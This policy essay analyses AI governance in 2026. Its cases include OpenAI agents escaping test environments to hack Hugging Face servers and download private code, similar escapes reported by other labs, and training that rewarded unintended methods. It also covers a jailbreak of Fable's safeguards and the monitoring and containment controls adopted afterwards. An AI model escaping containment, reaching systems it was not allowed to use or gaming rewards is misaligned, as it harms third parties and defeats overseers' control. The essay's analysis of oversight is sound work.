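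OpenAI's staff had three chances to act before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the 5 July problem didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen them in May. Before the Challenger launch, the NASA officials who approved flights likewise didn't know about the restriction on the boosters. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

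OpenAI called the incident a rare and unexpected combination of events. That partly fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents, since the agents combined several small weaknesses in ways nobody had foreseen. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents get out of their environment before, and they restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. In that respect, the incident looks more like the second fire at Rocky Flats, which happened after the first had already shown the danger.

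OpenAI's own training may also have encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that training sometimes rewarded models for results they got by methods OpenAI hadn't intended. But when OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, models attacked infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but less so for outsiders exposed to internal tests, in which companies deliberately remove safeguards.

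Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it told the public within about a day and published a detailed account five weeks later. By contrast, Hanford's neighbours waited 37 years to hear about the Green Run. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have disclosed a break-in as quickly if only it had known about it.

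The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, but later said closely following what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

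Other companies soon reported similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. OpenAI had reported a separate escape the day before it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Most of these disclosures came within weeks of one another, which suggests that companies either looked harder after July or became more willing to disclose what they already knew. A company that has reported no escapes may have better containment or may not have checked for them.

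### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time it had paused development over safety. The company said the break-in had made better security more urgent, but that it was also responding to an unreleased model, Astra. It had concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its framework required a pause at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

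The pause ended with stricter isolation and more monitoring. Under the new rules, automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then stop the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when the break-in lasted for days. OpenAI went ahead with smaller training runs but kept its largest planned runs on hold.

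These measures didn't prevent another escape. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls the company has since put in place. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must make an evidence-based case for safety, and a model must pass one review before employees can use it and another before release.

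The pauses show that a company will sometimes accept delay for the sake of safety, even while racing competitors. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to restart. The NRC, by contrast, kept Peach Bottom's reactors shut for two years, until the plant's owner convinced it that they were ready to restart.

### Outsiders with a desk inside the company

OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the July incident, and the two organisations published their own report. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside assessors longer-lasting access.

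Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries, because a company may have replaced a model by the time a late report about it appears.

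Comparing AI assessors to bank examiners overstates the assessors' power. A bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers, and the bank can't choose a different one. AI assessors depend on the company for access and can't make it stop anything, so they aren't overseers. They more closely resemble the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which struggled once officials stopped cooperating. Still, assessors who can watch daily work may notice a warning that one team has seen and another has missed, which an auditor reading a finished report probably wouldn't.

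### Competition, shareholders and founders

Safety measures take time and computing power. OpenAI estimated that its August controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. If that applied to a whole training run, a run that took a rival without such controls 100 days would take OpenAI 120 on the same equipment. DNA companies that screen their orders are at a similar disadvantage to those that don't.

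The direct cost of an accident can be small compared with a company's value. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July break-in. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 100,000 times the higher figure. Delays, lawsuits and lost trust could cost it far more, but those costs depend on what courts, customers and governments do.

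Going public puts more pressure on a company to grow, but it also forces the company to tell investors about serious risks. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was still trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, so it faced investors' expectations anyway.

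Anthropic has tried to limit shareholders' influence. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) explains the arrangement in its filing to go public:

- **The trust.** A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. Its power has no end date, but it can change.
- **The founders.** The seven co-founders together control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share for 90 days.

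In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This structure should make it easier for careful leaders to refuse a profitable but dangerous release. But it would also protect careless leaders from shareholders, leaving the trust as the main check on those leaders.

OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt how well such a check works in a crisis. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Investors objected, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. A non-profit foundation still appoints OpenAI's board, but the episode showed how hard it would be for the directors to use their power against the staff and investors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey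 Brin, hold about half of the votes.

Employees may be a stronger check because the companies need them. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report of 24 November 2026, found that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

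OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The second point is sound, since the July break-in involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. BP's refinery workers had been right to worry, and the AI employees' fears also deserve weight because many of them are worried even though they own shares and would lose money from a long delay.

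### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary agreement at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Companies that train and release frontier models agreed to four layers of checks:

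1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and afterwards. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

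The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The agreement sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text leaves open whether the four steps will later become law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the agreement only "a start".

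Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued for the Brookings Institution that the agreement lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favourable, and considered the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that the agreement would need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

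The four layers address a real weakness, because a board committee that hears from several teams might connect warnings like the ones OpenAI missed. On paper, the agreement is also stricter than the chemical industry's original Responsible Care program, because it requires an outside check from the start. But the certification that Responsible Care later added had no clear effect on accidents, and the AI auditors, unlike INPO's inspectors, have no regulator backing them. If an auditor finds that an AI company's controls don't work, the agreement leaves it to the company's own directors to fix them.

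## How the US government has used its power over frontier AI

Unlike the auditors in the Joint Commitment, the US government can force an AI company to act, and it did so in 2026. It made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. It also labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. In that dispute, the government was a customer that wanted fewer limits on the technology.

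### Voluntary testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main civilian tester of AI. It is part of NIST, which will also write the standards for DNA screening. The center opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release.

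CAISI's staff test whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack, and try to get past its safeguards. They tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do. In 2025, for example, they found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

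CAISI's testing is useful, and government testers can use classified threat information that most private assessors never see. But CAISI needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and it can't stop a release.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger part in testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how this should work:

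1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, helps to run classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. Its director decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
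3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Developers don't have to take part. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Some people opposed even this order. The White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign a nearly identical one in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein blamed the postponement on a few last-minute calls. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security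 Executive Order* (2026).

Classifying the tests makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them and avoids showing attackers what to aim for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company. The tests cover only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control. Because the 30 days come before a release, they do little about accidents during a company's internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later.

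### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing under the June order, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The requirement covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

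Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) give most of the dates. A source at Anthropic reported the 90-minute deadline.

| June and July 2026 (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models. It had told the government its plans several times, and officials had not objected |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards |
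| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrived |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lost access to Fable |
| 26 June | The government let Anthropic supply Mythos to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access to Fable |

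#### The legal basis

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign nationals use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users.

Officials used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without public rulemaking. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

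Commerce cited two legal provisions. One covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreign nationals from every country. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either provided enough legal basis for the restrictions. US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users receive answers and never see the model's weights or code, so the article calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as an export of the model.

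Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority more plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop cyberweapons. He was a law professor when he wrote this and has since joined Anthropic, according to Lawfare. But he pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it. An export lawyer wrote in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that, on one reading, the order was "the system working as designed". A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

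#### The evidence and the government's reasons

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident".

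Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said nobody had raised this suspicion in its talks with the White House.

The government had a reasonable case for acting fast. Nobody can undo an attack after a model has helped with it, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in seeing the problem as minor. Officials also believed that Mythos was more capable than any other model on the market, so a weakness in its safeguards could matter more than the same weakness in another model.

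In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company had since tested the claim and found that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It argued that if a narrow gap in a model's safeguards justified a recall, no company could release a new model, since probably none can make its safeguards perfect.

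Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 100 cybersecurity experts called for the government to reverse the order, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026).

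In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When legislators asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government could resolve this by publishing its assessment, with any dangerous details removed.

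#### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 US companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

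Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may well improve safety. But Anthropic made them while officials controlled whether it could sell its best product, and no published rule specified how much it had to promise.

#### An overseer without due process

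The episode shows that the US government can quickly stop a frontier AI company. Fable was offline worldwide less than five hours after the letter arrived. By comparison, the NRC took about two years after INPO's first warning to shut down Peach Bottom, and the FAA let the 737 MAX fly for more than four months after the first crash.

It also shows oversight without due process. Emergency orders often come before a hearing, which isn't a fault in itself, but a company should at least get written reasons, a published standard to meet and a prompt chance to put its case to someone who didn't make the decision. Anthropic got several phone calls with the officials who were threatening it. Kessler said other departments hadn't conducted a review because none was required. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, so a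 company has few ways to contest a mistake.

The lack of procedure could make oversight less effective as well as less fair. Officials had known about the release in advance and reversed themselves three days later, so a company that cooperates can't be confident that its release will stand. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon and at least five other companies had called officials before the shutdown. If such calls can take a rival's product off the market, some companies will be tempted to make them for competitive advantage, though Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money from this shutdown.

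### Voluntary limits on GPT-5.6

The government used the same power more gently with OpenAI. In late June the White House asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restrictions ended in early July.

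A White House official denied that OpenAI had received a "green light", saying the company hadn't needed one (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). That was formally true, but OpenAI agreed to the limits while Fable was offline, and another official had already said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. One person who spoke to Axios called this "a de-facto licensing regime". That seems a fair description, and such a regime is worse than an official one in at least one respect, because nobody has written down what a company must do to pass.

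### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The company relaxed its ordinary terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

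In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. Amodei refused. Trump and Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these measures in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the official record justifying them "slim".

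One argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials and the law normally decide what the armed forces may do, and those officials answer to voters in a way that a company's executives don't. Another is that a commander who relies on a model in an operation needs to know that it won't refuse a lawful task because its maker disapproves. The Pentagon also said that it didn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Joel Thayer made a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, though he accepted that a company may decline the government's business.

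Anthropic's limits mattered because a great deal is "lawful." No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change it. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the government generally can't wiretap an American without a warrant but can often acquire personal data from other sources. AI could make it much cheaper to combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people, so a legal practice could become far more intrusive than legislators expected.

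The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Instead, it used a law that the government had rarely invoked, as Notice & Comment points out. The main question is therefore whether the Pentagon could punish the company as well as stop buying from it.

Two federal courts have ruled differently because the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In August a judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May,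 Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, had called the label a "spectacular overreach" (Newsday).

The majority was right that a supplier can retrain a model in ways its customer would struggle to detect. But this is true of every AI supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms. A company that states its objections in a contract also seems less likely to sabotage its product than one that hides them. The stronger argument for the label is that judges know less than the Pentagon about military risks and should be slow to overrule it.

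The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

The dispute also made the June order harder to trust. Sacks denied any connection between the two, and nobody has shown one. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Government agencies were among the organisations allowed to use Mythos later that month, although Trump had told every agency in February to stop using the company's products. When one government buys, promotes and polices a technology, a company can't easily tell which of these roles a demand comes from. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict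 between producing weapons material and protecting people from it.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) adds that the NSA wanted a small team to coordinate with it on any further work. The companies had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that their models had found.

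OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a weakness before anyone can replace the affected system helps attackers. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it can gain from a weakness that stays unfixed. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before warning the company. Someone stole the agency's attack code, and in 2017 hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

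The value of a pause depends on how soon someone else would find the same weaknesses. If a foreign laboratory is a year behind, a pause gives defenders at most a year, and they benefit only if they know enough to replace vulnerable systems in that time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. That seems right for research on stronger codes, but the case for limits is better for models that can turn a weakness into a working attack.

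### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). The task force has a 120-day deadline, which falls on 1 February 2027 if it runs from the announcement.

An intelligence chief can gather classified evidence that civilian testers may not see, and can get the agencies to share it. But the public may see little of the reasoning behind the task force's advice. After the Fable order, the most useful thing the task force could produce is a written standard for when the government will block a model and what a company must show to have the block lifted.

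### What California, New York and Illinois require

State laws on frontier AI do less to stop a company than the Fable order did, but they apply published rules to every company they cover. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

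New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. It requires large frontier developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Joint Commitment also promises outside checks, but the Illinois audits will be legally required.

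These fines are tiny for the largest developers. A $1 million penalty is less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation. The laws may work mainly by creating evidence, because if a company publishes a framework and then ignores it, prosecutors, investors and injured people can use that against it.

The reporting duties also have a gap. California generally counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. If agents broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify, even though the airlines' reporting system exists to collect this kind of early warning.

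The federal government may also try to override state AI laws. Trump signed an order on pre-empting them in December 2025, which Lathrop GPM sees as a foundation for the June order. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests models with their developers' consent and publishes research. It is probably the closest foreign equivalent of CAISI, and like CAISI it can't block a release. It helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but Britain still had no say when the US government cut off access to the model, which British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using, according to the member of parliament Al Carns.

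The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs to this group. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

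The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times New York's limit for a first violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its findings and let it respond. The company can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know whether it would act as quickly as the US government did in June.

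## Who should run AGI development, and which historical lessons apply

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 without owning any part of the company. Some people want the state to go further and run AGI development itself, or at least own half of the companies. Others want companies to stay in charge under stricter rules that either a government or the industry would enforce.

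| Arrangement | Who would run it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised AGI project | A government, probably using staff from today's companies | The government's own leaders, unless legislators create an independent board |
| Public ownership | Companies in which the state holds half or all of the shares | The state, as both shareholder and regulator |
| Private development under government rules | Companies | A government agency |
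| Self-regulatory organisation | Companies | A body that the companies pay for, perhaps under a government agency |

### A single government project

According to TBPN Digest (2026), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI companies would in effect become part of a government-led national security project. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

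The best argument for a single project is that it would remove the pressure on American companies to neglect safety in order to beat each other. A single project could also use the government's own defences against spies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, found both benefits less certain than they look. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Having only one developer would also remove the reasons competitors have to examine each other's models and publish safety research.

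A single AGI project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more tempting target, and foreign governments might attack it sooner. The Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, but Soviet spies still obtained its bomb designs. Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to protect AGI from weaker thieves than from China.

Forethought's strongest objection is that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have the skill and the motive to expose its abuses, and the project would be closely tied to the president. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though it called this very uncertain.

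If a government centralises AGI anyway, the design of the project will matter a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, took no position on whether to have one, but proposed seven features to make it safer:

1. **Fast reporting of dangers.** Technical staff report to leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Staff can also dissent anonymously through a representative.
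2. **Pause rules.** Both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency halt, and each new stage needs a written case that it is safe.
3. **A board with binding authority.** Congress gives technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models.
4. **Audits and risk monitoring.** The people who estimate the risk of catastrophe are not the ones who manage it.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It tracks rival countries and plans for crises such as a stolen model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
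6. **A verification project.** It develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board sets limits on what AI systems may do when they help to build their successors.

The first feature borrows from a US system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A similar channel might have helped NASA before the Challenger launch, when senior officials didn't hear about the engineers' objections.

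The board is the most important feature because it would be the project's only true overseer. It would have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but the Energy Department refused that board's requests for information despite its legal right to it. A president who considered AGI vital to national security would have an even stronger motive to ignore an inconvenient board.

### Public ownership

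In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a public fund. The government would get votes and as many board seats as the other owners. Sanders argued that companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the profits and be able to block harmful decisions.

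Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June to create a $7 trillion AI sovereign wealth fund (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). It would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026).

Government directors could learn about a company's safety problems before the public did, an advantage over an outside regulator. But the government would also profit from the companies it was supposed to restrain. If a safety delay cut a company's value by $10 billion, the public fund would lose $5 billion. Because the fund would pay citizens directly, voters might come to dislike safety rules that reduced their payments.

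The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for full nationalisation of AI without compensation in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He argued that a few rich men should not control what he called a weapon of mass destruction, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take it from them. If AI is as dangerous as its developers say, it is fair to ask why private citizens should own it.

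The legal route is doubtful, though. The act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and make companies accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to use these powers to stop private companies from training frontier models without formally nationalising them, but that even this use is contested. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

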